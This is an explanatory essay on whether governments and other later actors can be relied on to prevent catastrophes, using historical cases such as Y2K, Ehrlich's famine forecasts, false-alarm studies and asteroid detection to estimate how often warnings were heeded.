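# Can Later Actors Be Relied On to Prevent Catastrophes? The Historical Record of Averted and Unaverted Disasters

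## The argument that later actors will prevent catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe usually concern dangers some years away, which leaves time to act. Many people discount these forecasts because they expect governments, firms or individuals to notice the danger and stop it. This expectation affects how much to do now about pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because work done today adds little if others will do it later. It is an empirical claim about how people behave under threat, and its defenders support it mainly with history.

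An *intervening actor* is a person, firm, institution or government that could stop or limit a danger and acts after somebody has foreseen it or after it has begun. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. An *averted catastrophe* is a real danger that would probably have caused large-scale harm if somebody had not intervened. A *false alarm* is a prediction of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had intervened. The two look the same afterwards, so telling them apart requires a judgement about the counterfactual.

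A *base rate* is the share of cases in a class that end in a given way, which forecasters use as a starting estimate for a new case. The *reference class* is the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be used for this estimate. If governments had stopped 70 of 100 comparable dangers, forecasters would start with a 70% chance that they would stop the next one. The main difficulty is deciding which past cases are comparable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, rejects the classes that forecasters have proposed for human extinction through AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. It argues that none of these is relevant to whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

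A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. There is no agreed threshold, but the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked its panel of experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its future potential. Humanity can't use the experience of one existential catastrophe to prepare better for the next, as the survivors of a global catastrophe can.

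### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

The boldest version of the argument comes from Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. In an interview included in the LessWrong post *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, he stated what he called his law of slow-moving disasters, that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He applied it there to the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. He thought the Singularity very probable and expected it to turn out all right.

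Adams also listed failed predictions, which a reader quoted in a comment on Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Thomas Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but farmers improved their methods. People of Adams's generation expected a global nuclear war that has not come. Oil was expected to run out, but the United States became a net provider of energy. The American debt was expected to destroy the economy, but the deficit shrank. In remarks that the advocacy group FreedomWorks reposted as *The Future?*, Adams applied the same reasoning to global warming, arguing that earlier predictions of global doom had failed because of human resourcefulness, which no climate model can predict.

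A plausible explanation is that a visible danger gives the people in its path a motive to act, and if the danger is slow, they also have time. The blog Fabius Maximus (2018) describes how companies responded to rising oil prices after 1999 by exploring more, using energy more efficiently and developing new sources. It also says that everybody knew about the year-2000 computer fault (Y2K), and that the publicity led to large and successful repair programmes. The blog argues that social collapses mostly come from problems that few people expected, such as the failure of American banks in 1930–32 and the crash of 2008. This position is more careful than Adams's because it makes safety depend on somebody seeing the danger.

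Adams's list is weak evidence because he chose the cases and included no failures. Readers of Schubert's essay also disputed the entries one by one. Malthus had said that food would run short if population grew without limit, but he did not think such growth was inevitable. Debt can grow even while the deficit shrinks. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, which makes it an odd example of a disaster that people foresaw and avoided.

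Under the interview with Adams, another reader listed disasters that nobody fixed in time: the Mongol invasions, Hitler, pre-industrial deforestation, tobacco, overfishing and the African slave trade, with antibiotic resistance still undecided. One participant asked what "in time" could mean for such cases, and whose response counts. American smoking deaths had fallen within a few decades of the first clear evidence of harm, which looks like a fix. His opponent answered that smoking deaths worldwide were still rising some sixty years after researchers had established the danger, and that a problem isn't fixed while it is getting worse. Adams's law specifies neither a deadline nor a measure of harm, so a defender can count almost any long disaster as one that people are still fixing.

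It is also disputed whether slow onset helps later actors. According to a Wilson Center report on slow threats, small changes that add up over decades fall outside the period for which governments budget and plan. American political appointees stay for two years on average and tend to treat such problems as low priorities, if they notice them at all. Slow problems can also leave less time to act than they appear to. In *All distant problems are not created equally* (2008), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Jamais Cascio gives the example of a climate three degrees below a disaster point with two degrees of further warming already unavoidable, which leaves a margin of only one degree. A government that waits until the harm is close will be too late to prevent it, even after decades of notice.

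People often confuse Adams's argument with two others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Earth Day, Doomsday, and Chicken Little*, describes how climate sceptics fall back on the claim that the doomsayers have always been wrong. That claim treats past warnings as false alarms and gives no credit to people who intervened. Econlib's *What Me Worry* (2006) argues from survival that people could not have been lucky a million times in a row, so true disasters must be very rare and "as a rule, disasters are milder than predicted". The same reasoning would apply whether past dangers were imaginary or somebody dealt with them, and only survivors can use it. These differences matter because a new warning may deserve little attention if past ones were false alarms, but is a reason to start working if people averted the catastrophes by hard work.

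### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert defended a weaker claim than Adams's law. He argued that people who predict the future often underestimate how much others will do to avoid bad outcomes. He called this *sleepwalk bias*, because these forecasters assume that society will sleepwalk into disaster. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective against a bloody revolution, and forecasts of environmental disaster, resource shortages and Y2K. Schubert accepted that people do sometimes sleepwalk, but argued that forecasts underestimate preventive action on average. He considered this a *pro tanto* reason for less pessimism, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

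He named two causes. The first is that extending an existing trend takes much less mental effort than working out who will notice it, what they will want and what they will be able to do. The second is that speakers confuse pure predictions, which state what they would bet on, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody takes appropriate action. A warning that listeners take for a prediction will sound too gloomy.

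Suppose that a disaster has an 80% chance if nobody responds and a 10% chance if governments respond, and that governments will respond with a probability of 90%. The warning is 80%. The prediction is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. Both figures are correct, and a critic who later sees no disaster has refuted neither. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Not every failed forecaster can use this defence. Bailey (2023), in *Reality and Rhetoric in Environmental Discourse*, quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich had ruled out the possibility that a response would prevent deaths on this scale, so his prediction was unconditional, and it was wrong.

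Speakers may also have a motive for blurring conditional and unconditional forecasts. Schubert pointed out that "disaster will follow if we do nothing" is a weak message when everybody knows that somebody will do something. An unconditional forecast moves people more. If it moves them enough to prevent the disaster, the forecast turns out to be false, which may be what the forecaster wanted. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter Unfolding Atlas, recommends conditional forecasts, with one probability if society responds and another if it does not. The essay suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk comes from forecasters assuming different responses without saying so.

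A comment on that essay corrects it mathematically. Let *f(p)* be the true chance of disaster once forecasters have announced the chance *p*. If *f* is continuous, *f(p) = p* for at least one value of *p*, and forecasters who announce that value will be right. With *f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p*, for example, the consistent forecast is 40%. The paradox remains only when *f* is discontinuous. If a government acts only when the announced chance is at least 50%, and its action cuts the true chance from 80% to 10%, no announcement can be accurate.

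Readers gave Schubert examples of disasters that had left time to act. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left partly empty. Hitler opened a second front although his generals had long warned against one, and in 2008 traders trusted the monetary authorities to contain the danger. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and that these cases don't show whether people expect this more often than it happens. One reader observed that settling the question would require gathering a representative sample of warnings and checking how they turned out, which later researchers have attempted.

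The discussion did lead him to add a list of conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will occur, or the relevant actors cannot easily observe it, as with the financial crisis.
- They can observe it, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns.
- Conflicts stand in the way, or free-riding, where each actor leaves the cost to the others.
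- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guessed that forecasters underestimate these differences. They expect a similar amount of sleepwalking for every risk, though it varies a great deal, so he recommended modelling the response to each risk separately.

The Covid-19 pandemic was an early test. The LessWrong essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) collects predictions, some by government scientists, that foretold worse outcomes, weaker compliance or no serious measures at all. It argues that these forecasters missed the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect ("we who are about to die don't want to"). Governments and individuals react strongly once danger is close, even if they planned badly beforehand. Because the essay collects predictions that were too pessimistic, it is evidence that this bias exists but a poor guide to how common it is. A strong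 late reaction also helps only if there is still time to prevent the harm.

### The argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, applied the question to human-level AI. By "elites" he meant the world's leading decision-makers. Muehlhauser's *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) sets out what he called an argument for hope, and credits its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. Neither man endorsed it as stated. In outline it runs:

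1. If visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably precede AI.
3. Elites will therefore probably take safety measures.
4. If they take them, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser supported the first premise by citing the effective measures against asteroid risk and the large sums spent on limiting climate change. He added that selfishness may favour safety more with AI than with climate change, since an AI disaster would also harm the decision-makers. For the second premise, he noted that progress in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly followed smooth curves and that conceptual insights often take years of tinkering. He supported the last premise by suggesting that leaders can find the best experts by simple means, such as looking for Nobel prizes, that early AI systems could help solve safety problems,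 and that arms races can be overcome.

Muehlhauser warned that the argument is not deductively valid. One reason is that its premises are only probable. If each of the three has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is about 51%. He also had reservations about the premises themselves. He argued that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, citing the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%, and he expected the safety measures to be insufficient. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered the title question "probably not".

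Others have since been more hopeful. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued that in many stories of AI disaster society notices the danger too late or hardly responds, and that clear signs already contradicted this. He wanted people to reconsider which parts of the problem others would solve without their help, though he did not recommend relaxing. One of the signs he cited was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

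### The chain of steps

The disputes above are about different steps in an intervention. An intervention succeeds only if somebody detects the danger, people with the power to respond act on the warning, enough of them cooperate, the remedy works, and it arrives in time. Each of Schubert's five conditions makes one of these five steps harder.

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 95% per step it is 77%, and at 80% it is 33%. A person can therefore be right to trust scientists to detect a danger, ministers to listen and engineers to find a remedy, and still overestimate the chance that all of this will happen. The method can also be misused to make success look unlikely, because anyone can lower the result by dividing the process into more steps. It is fair only when every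 step is necessary and the estimates allow for second attempts.

Defenders of the argument can reply that more than one actor can intervene. Suppose that three actors each have a 59% chance of preventing a catastrophe and that one success is enough. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.41³, or about 7%, so the chance of prevention rises to about 93%.

Everything now depends on independence. Imagine that all three governments rely on one monitoring network. If it misses the danger, they all miss it, so detection succeeds or fails once for the whole group. The chance of rescue becomes 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.9⁴)³], or 86%. Each further step that they have in common lowers it again:

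| Steps that the three actors share | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| One | 86% |
| Two | 79% |
| Three | 72% |
| Four | 66% |
| All five | 59% |

With four shared steps, about four fifths of the gain from having three actors is lost, and with five, the second and third actors add nothing.

Shared errors of judgement have the same effect as shared equipment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, reports a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that language models overestimate much the same things as human forecasters, having learned from the same information. A forecaster might correct a mistaken initial estimate after meeting a colleague who disagrees, but consulting a model with the same bias will reinforce the mistake.

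## How past warnings turned out

The researchers who have tried to count how warnings turned out all used narrower samples than the representative one Schubert's reader asked for. Some collected predictions of doom, others collected alarms that critics had called false, and one collected disasters. Their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because their samples differed.

### Counts of warnings

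Forecasts of climate apocalypse have the worst record. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed 79 of them, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had passed their dates, and all 48 had failed. The other 31 were not yet due. These figures come from *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from Rode and Fischbeck's university, Carnegie Mellon.

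The sample could hardly have included a successful forecast of apocalypse. As Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can observe such forecasts "only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Some predictions were milder, such as Prince Charles's repeated warnings of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse", and people would have noticed if one of those had come true. The 48 failures are therefore some evidence against these forecasters, but much weaker than 48 failed weather forecasts would be.

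The 48 expired predictions are also unrepresentative of the full 79. Only 11 of the 79 date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the expired ones were made since then, with deadlines of about twenty years or less. Predictions with more distant deadlines cannot have failed yet.

About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did in fewer than half of theirs. The forecasts that left it out had more search results, so anyone who judges forecasters by the predictions they have heard will mostly be judging overconfident ones.

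The figure of 48 also combines dangers that never existed, dangers that somebody reduced, and dangers that are arriving later than predicted. Fischbeck allowed for this when he said that adaptation and mitigation may keep rising seas from causing apocalyptic floods. Prince Charles had warned of what would happen if nobody acted, so the date passing without disaster disproves his warning only if nobody acted.

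Warnings about ordinary health hazards have proved true more often. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. Mazur chose old cases because a generation of further research had changed the verdict on many of them. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid (58%) and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often true if they came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or an advocacy group. Warnings that journalists had hyped were no more or less likely to be true.

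Lawless picked his cases because they had caused controversy, long before Mazur judged them, which makes this the fairest of the samples. But it has only 31 cases, so even if they had been drawn at random, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 41% to 75%. Valid warnings can also go unheeded, so validity is only part of what matters here.

### The strict definition of a false alarm

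Critics of regulation have long claimed that governments act on too many imaginary dangers. They blame the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a well-founded suspicion without waiting for proof. Hansen and Tickner tested the claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific panels or, where no panel had reported, with those of national agencies and peer-reviewed research.

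Only four of the 88 met their definition. Their list breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
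| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The result depends heavily on the definition, which requires that regulators took measures against the suspected risk and that later evidence shows with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

The first condition excludes alarms that governments ignored. Large studies found no link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and ten of the original article's thirteen authors later retracted its suggestion of one. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and fewer British parents vaccinated their children because of it. Hansen and Tickner do not count it because no government restricted the vaccine. Their definition works for studying over-regulation but not for measuring how often warnings are wrong.

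The second condition is hard to meet because scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. When the chapter appeared, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If evidence of safety is this scarce, many harmless things will stay among the unresolved cases for decades.

The criteria for classifying something as a real risk are less strict. Hansen and Tickner put acid rain in this group because it had damaged some sensitive high-elevation forests in the eastern United States, although a government research programme had found no known harm to most forests. A warning could therefore exaggerate the damage many times over and still count as correct. This matters little when deciding whether to regulate at all, but it matters a great deal when assessing forecasts of catastrophe, where the dispute is usually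 about scale.

The four accepted cases are 5% of the 88, but looser definitions give a much higher share. Adding the 11 alarms that led to no regulation raises it to 17%, and also adding all 32 unresolved cases raises it to 53%. The last figure is an extreme, since some of the unresolved suspicions will probably prove right.

The 88 cases came largely from a few authors who were arguing that society overreacts, so the 5% measures how often such authors were right by a strict standard. None of these percentages is the share of all warnings that were false. Experts also disagree about individual cases. The list includes mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate as alleged false alarms from Mazur's book, but Hansen and Tickner judged both to be real risks. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

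The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* reports conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with failures to act. The comparison is unsound because the agency was looking for failures when it chose its cases. All 14 case studies in the first volume, from 2001, concerned dangers that people had warned about but nobody had prevented. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency again chose the topics for the second volume on the advice of its editors and scientific advisers, and nine of the ten chapters on health hazards describe failures, including the one on leaded petrol. These histories show that long delays happen even when the evidence is good, but not how common such delays are.

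Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare because regulators work slowly, face lawsuits from industry and usually want strong evidence before they act, which screens out most mistaken warnings. If so, their rarity is less reassuring, because the same process would also delay many correct warnings.

### A count of disasters

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted catastrophes that had happened, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He divided each death toll by the world's population at the time and found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 had killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and 11 of the 17 began after 1500. That is about two per century, or a 2% chance in any given year.

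The number of qualifying events depends heavily on the threshold. A draft of the same essay, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists 11 events since 1500: six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. Seven of these killed between 1.1% and 1.3% of humanity, so modest errors in old death tolls could remove most of them. Raising the threshold to 1.5% leaves only three: the Second World War, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and an epidemic in sixteenth-century Mexico.

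Steinhardt also estimated that a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about 5% over 25 years. The only two such events on his list, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, happened before 1500. He therefore extrapolated from the smaller disasters, assuming that the chance of an event falls in proportion to its severity, so that one ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely.

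The count is most hopeful for the period since about 1950. Nine famines and five major wars passed the lower threshold of 0.1% in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each did in the second. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage explain the decline in famines, and American dominance probably explains the decline in wars, though that dominance may now be weakening. Farmers, engineers and diplomats may deserve much of the credit, but a list of disasters cannot show whether they do, because it leaves out the ones they prevented.

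It cannot give a success rate for the same reason. If there were 22 dangers since 1500 that could have killed 1% of humanity, people stopped half of them. If there were 1,100, people stopped 99%. The list would contain the same 11 events either way. (It could also never contain an event that killed everybody.)

### Why the counts do not add up to a success rate

Calculating the share of real dangers that people averted requires a count of all real dangers, including those that did their damage. None of these studies had a full list. Rode and Fischbeck started from extreme predictions, Hansen and Tickner from accusations of overreaction, the agency's editors mainly from failures to act, and Steinhardt from disasters. Mazur came closest to a neutral starting point, but he judged whether warnings were valid, not whether anyone responded in time.

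Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and that people avert 30 of these while the other 20 become disasters. Someone who collects failed predictions will find 80, the 30 averted catastrophes and the 50 false alarms, and conclude that forecasters are usually wrong. If they collect disasters instead, they will find 20, each with an ignored warning, and conclude that nobody listens. In this example, people avert 30 of the 50 real dangers, or 60%.

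Now suppose only 10 of the 80 uneventful cases were averted catastrophes and the other 70 were false alarms. Both collectors would find exactly what they found before, but the success rate would fall to 10 out of 30, or 33%. Gathering more cases in the same way would not help them, because they need to know what would have happened in each uneventful case if nobody had acted.

Past warnings are difficult to judge because of the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful prevention leaves no visible harm, so the danger later looks exaggerated. Nitrites in bacon are a small example. In the 1970s scientists found that these preservatives react in the body to form substances that cause cancer, but a ban would have increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound to block the reaction.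 Hansen and Tickner report that nearly all bacon was soon free of measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Two critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

Sometimes a group goes unprotected, and what happens to it shows what would have happened without precautions. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after it had reached only 40 million of some 200 million Americans, because of a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The virus did not return anywhere in the world that winter. The warning was a false alarm, since the programme can't explain why the roughly 160 million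 unvaccinated Americans were spared.

A false alarm may still have been a reasonable decision. Hansen and Tickner argue that much of the science in 1976 suggested the swine flu virus would return, and that it could have killed millions. Luck can also turn a sound warning into a false alarm. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to ruin the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

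### The year 2000 problem

People cite the year 2000 computer problem as an example of both a successful rescue and a pointless panic. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Many people feared that payrolls, banks and the microchips inside lifts and aircraft would fail together on 1 January. Governments and companies spent about US$300 billion on repairs, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. The day passed with minor faults.

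In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had published sceptical articles before the event, so he was defending his own forecast, but he had made it before the outcome was known. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems. He bases his case against the rest of the spending mainly on places that did little to prepare.

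English-speaking countries ran large official programmes to prepare for the Y2K bug. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and some Western governments planned to evacuate diplomatic staff from Eastern Europe. Quiggin found no sign of serious failures in these countries. One Australian government report noted that a Slovenian weekly magazine had the wrong date. Officials in the United States had also worried about small businesses because many were not ready, but few reported problems.

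Quiggin adds that 1999 had already tested many systems, since many organisations began their 2000 financial year then. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about the problem, expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999 and 65% on or after 1 January 2000. On that forecast, there would be nearly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

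The argument is stronger against a catastrophe than against a few serious faults. If 100 critical failures had been due in 2000, about 54 should have happened in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would have been almost zero. If only two had been due, about one should have happened in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 34%. These figures assume that failures are independent. Problems in accounting systems may also be a poor guide to problems in hospital equipment, which doesn't use financial years.

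Defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison between countries. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, made the same objection to a claim by the market research company IDC that the world had overspent by US$70 billion. This explanation is reasonable for Vietnam or Bulgaria but weaker for Italy, a rich industrial country. IDC's estimate was also much milder than Quiggin's. If the total was US$300 billion, IDC considered less than a quarter of it excessive.

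Another reply is that the countries were not independent of each other. Officials suggested that the repairs had also benefited those who failed to prepare. If an American supplier corrects its software, its Italian customers receive the corrected version without any work of their own. Italy's experience therefore shows what happens when one country does little while others do a lot, not what would have happened if nobody had done anything. *Rankin On Thursday* reports that one low spender, The Gambia, did have major problems on the night.

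More direct evidence comes from engineers who had worked on the repairs and responded as readers when Quiggin's *Y2K* returned to the subject 25 years later. One, who had been a software engineer for medical laboratories, recalled finding faults that would have affected a company that did tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Laboratory samples perish and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure would have created a dangerous backlog. His team also found an unrelated fault that would have stopped a critical file from working in September 2001.

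Another reader had tested large payment systems and found no real faults. He still suspected that Australia's welfare payments would have failed without repairs, though probably only for hours or days. A third reader remembered filling in a compliance form for a calculator program that never used the date.

These recollections come from people with a professional stake in the work, but some describe a direct test of what would have happened without repairs, which historians can rarely perform. Engineers set the clock forward on a separate test system and watched whether the program failed. The failures establish that individual faults were real, but not that they would have spread from one system to another and stopped a whole economy.

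The American government's final report supports both sides. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had date faults, so the problem was widespread. The public had noticed almost none of these faults because the companies had repaired them quickly. Quiggin had recommended this approach, which he called "fix on failure", for most systems, but not for those that cannot be allowed to fail.

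Public opinion doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers after the event, 63% thought the problem had been mostly hype. People would believe this if the danger had been imaginary, but the preparedness paradox predicts that they would also believe it if engineers had removed a real one. Quiggin complains that neither Australia nor the United States seriously evaluated the costs and benefits, and the evidence for such an evaluation is now much harder to collect.

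Much of the dispute comes from treating two warnings as one. It was right to warn that particular laboratories, payrolls and payment systems would break down, and engineers averted much of that harm. The warning that civilisation would break down was very probably a false alarm, because the countries that had prepared least showed no sign of it. Many governments feared something between the two, widespread disruption, and on that question the evidence favours Quiggin but doesn't prove him right.

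### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve. In 1970 he went further, predicting that 100–200 million people a year would be starving to death within ten years. Famines continued, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* attributes this mainly to the Green Revolution, the spread of new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice.

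Work to breed better wheat had begun long before Ehrlich's warning. In the 1940s Mexico imported half of its grain, and its government feared famine. The agriculture ministry and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, brought in biologists, including Norman Borlaug, who spent decades breeding wheat with larger kernels and shorter stems. Mexico was exporting wheat by 1963, five years before Ehrlich's forecast. By 1980 yields had doubled in India and Pakistan.

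Ehrlich therefore cannot take credit for the new wheat. The work on it began because of an earlier fear of famine in a different country, so it was still a response to a warning. Later warnings may have helped the seeds spread, since the Green Revolution sped up at about the time Ehrlich was writing, but timing alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be records showing that officials or donors paid for seed, fertiliser or irrigation because the forecasts had alarmed them.

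It is also uncertain how many people would have died without the new varieties. The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity largely corrects itself, because high prices encourage people to find more of a resource or to replace it. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich chose US$200 worth of each of five metals. All five had fallen in price by 1990, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07. Copper became cheaper partly because investors opened new production and telephone companies started to replace copper wire with optical fibre.

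Simon's argument applies less well to famine than to copper. Hungry people cannot wait for a substitute the way a manufacturer can, and if they have no money, their need does not raise the price of food. Markets would probably have prevented some of the deaths that Ehrlich predicted, but it is hard to believe that they would have doubled wheat yields as quickly without the breeders.

The people who did most to prevent the famines had started about 25 years before the famous warning, which weakens the case for relying on later actors. If the Mexican government had left the problem to its successors, the wheat would not have been ready when India and Pakistan needed it. Borlaug still considered the problem unsolved in 1970, when he said the Green Revolution had given humanity "a breathing space" that would be only temporary unless population growth slowed.

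Forecasts of pollution from the same period had more influence on events. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that city dwellers would need gas masks within a decade. Some 20 million Americans demonstrated on the first Earth Day that year, and Congress then passed strong laws on air, water and endangered species. The historian Paul Sabin, interviewed by Smithsonian Magazine, thinks the predictions helped win support for these laws but had no such effect on energy and mineral production. The market was unlikely to solve the problem, because the people who suffered from dirty air were not the ones who profited from the pollution. The gas mask forecast was still an exaggeration, and nobody can say how close American cities would have come to it without these laws.

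### Eight cases under two standards

The success rate depends on how much evidence a historian requires before crediting anyone with averting a catastrophe. Under a strict standard, a catastrophe counts as averted only if good evidence shows that large-scale harm was coming and that action after the warning prevented most of it. Without this evidence, a case counts as a false alarm if little harm occurred. If the only proven harm came before the action, the response counts as late, or as a failure if that harm was already widespread.

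Under a generous standard, a disaster counts as averted if the danger was plausible, somebody worked against it and the worst did not happen. The work can have begun at any time, so a late response does not count as a failure if it eventually brought the harm under control.

| Case | Strict | Generous | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | False alarm | Averted | Engineers fixed real faults, but countries that did little had few problems |
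| Ehrlich's famines | False alarm | Averted | New wheat helped to prevent them, but the work began before his warning |
| Swine flu, 1976 | False alarm | False alarm | The virus did not return, even among the unvaccinated |
| Corn blight, 1971 | False alarm | False alarm | The weather probably limited the damage |
| Acid rain in the United States | Late response | Averted | Some forests suffered before controls; wider damage was only a possibility |
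| Ozone depletion | Averted | Averted | Governments acted before most of the expected harm |
| Leaded petrol | Failure | Late response | Most American children had raised lead levels before the phase-out took effect |
| First World War | Failure | Failure | The crisis lasted over a month and nobody stopped it |

By the strict standard, four of the eight warnings were about real dangers, and people averted one of them, or 25%. By the generous standard, six were about real dangers, and people averted four, or 67%. The strict standard treats the year 2000 problem and the famines as false alarms, which are left out of the calculation, while the generous standard counts both as real dangers that people averted. Reclassifying the year 2000 problem raises the rate from 25% to 40%, and reclassifying the famines as well raises it to 50%. Counting acid rain as averted then raises it to 67%.

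Counting late responses as successes would raise the strict rate from 25% to 50% and the generous rate from 67% to 83%. Adding the Second World War as a ninth case, and another failure, would lower the original rates to 20% and 57%.

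## Detecting a danger before it strikes

All eight of those cases began with a warning, but somebody has to detect a danger before anyone can warn of it.

Early detection has three requirements. People must know that a type of hazard exists, or they won't look for it. The hazard must produce a sign they can observe before the harm begins. The sign must appear early enough for the remedy to work. Two days' notice is enough to evacuate a village but not to develop a vaccine.

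The *hit rate* is the share of harmful events that followed a correct warning. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of uneventful cases in which somebody gave a warning. Judging a forecaster requires both, because one who warns of a flood every day will have a perfect hit rate. When the event is rare, a warning system can be useful even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose that floods strike on 10 days out of 1,000, and that a forecaster has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The forecaster will give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones.

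### Asteroids

Asteroids come closest to meeting all three requirements. Astronomers know about the hazard, can see the objects through telescopes, and can often calculate their orbits decades ahead.

In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or about 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that by that month they had found 874 and estimated that about 50 remained, which puts the share found at about 95%.

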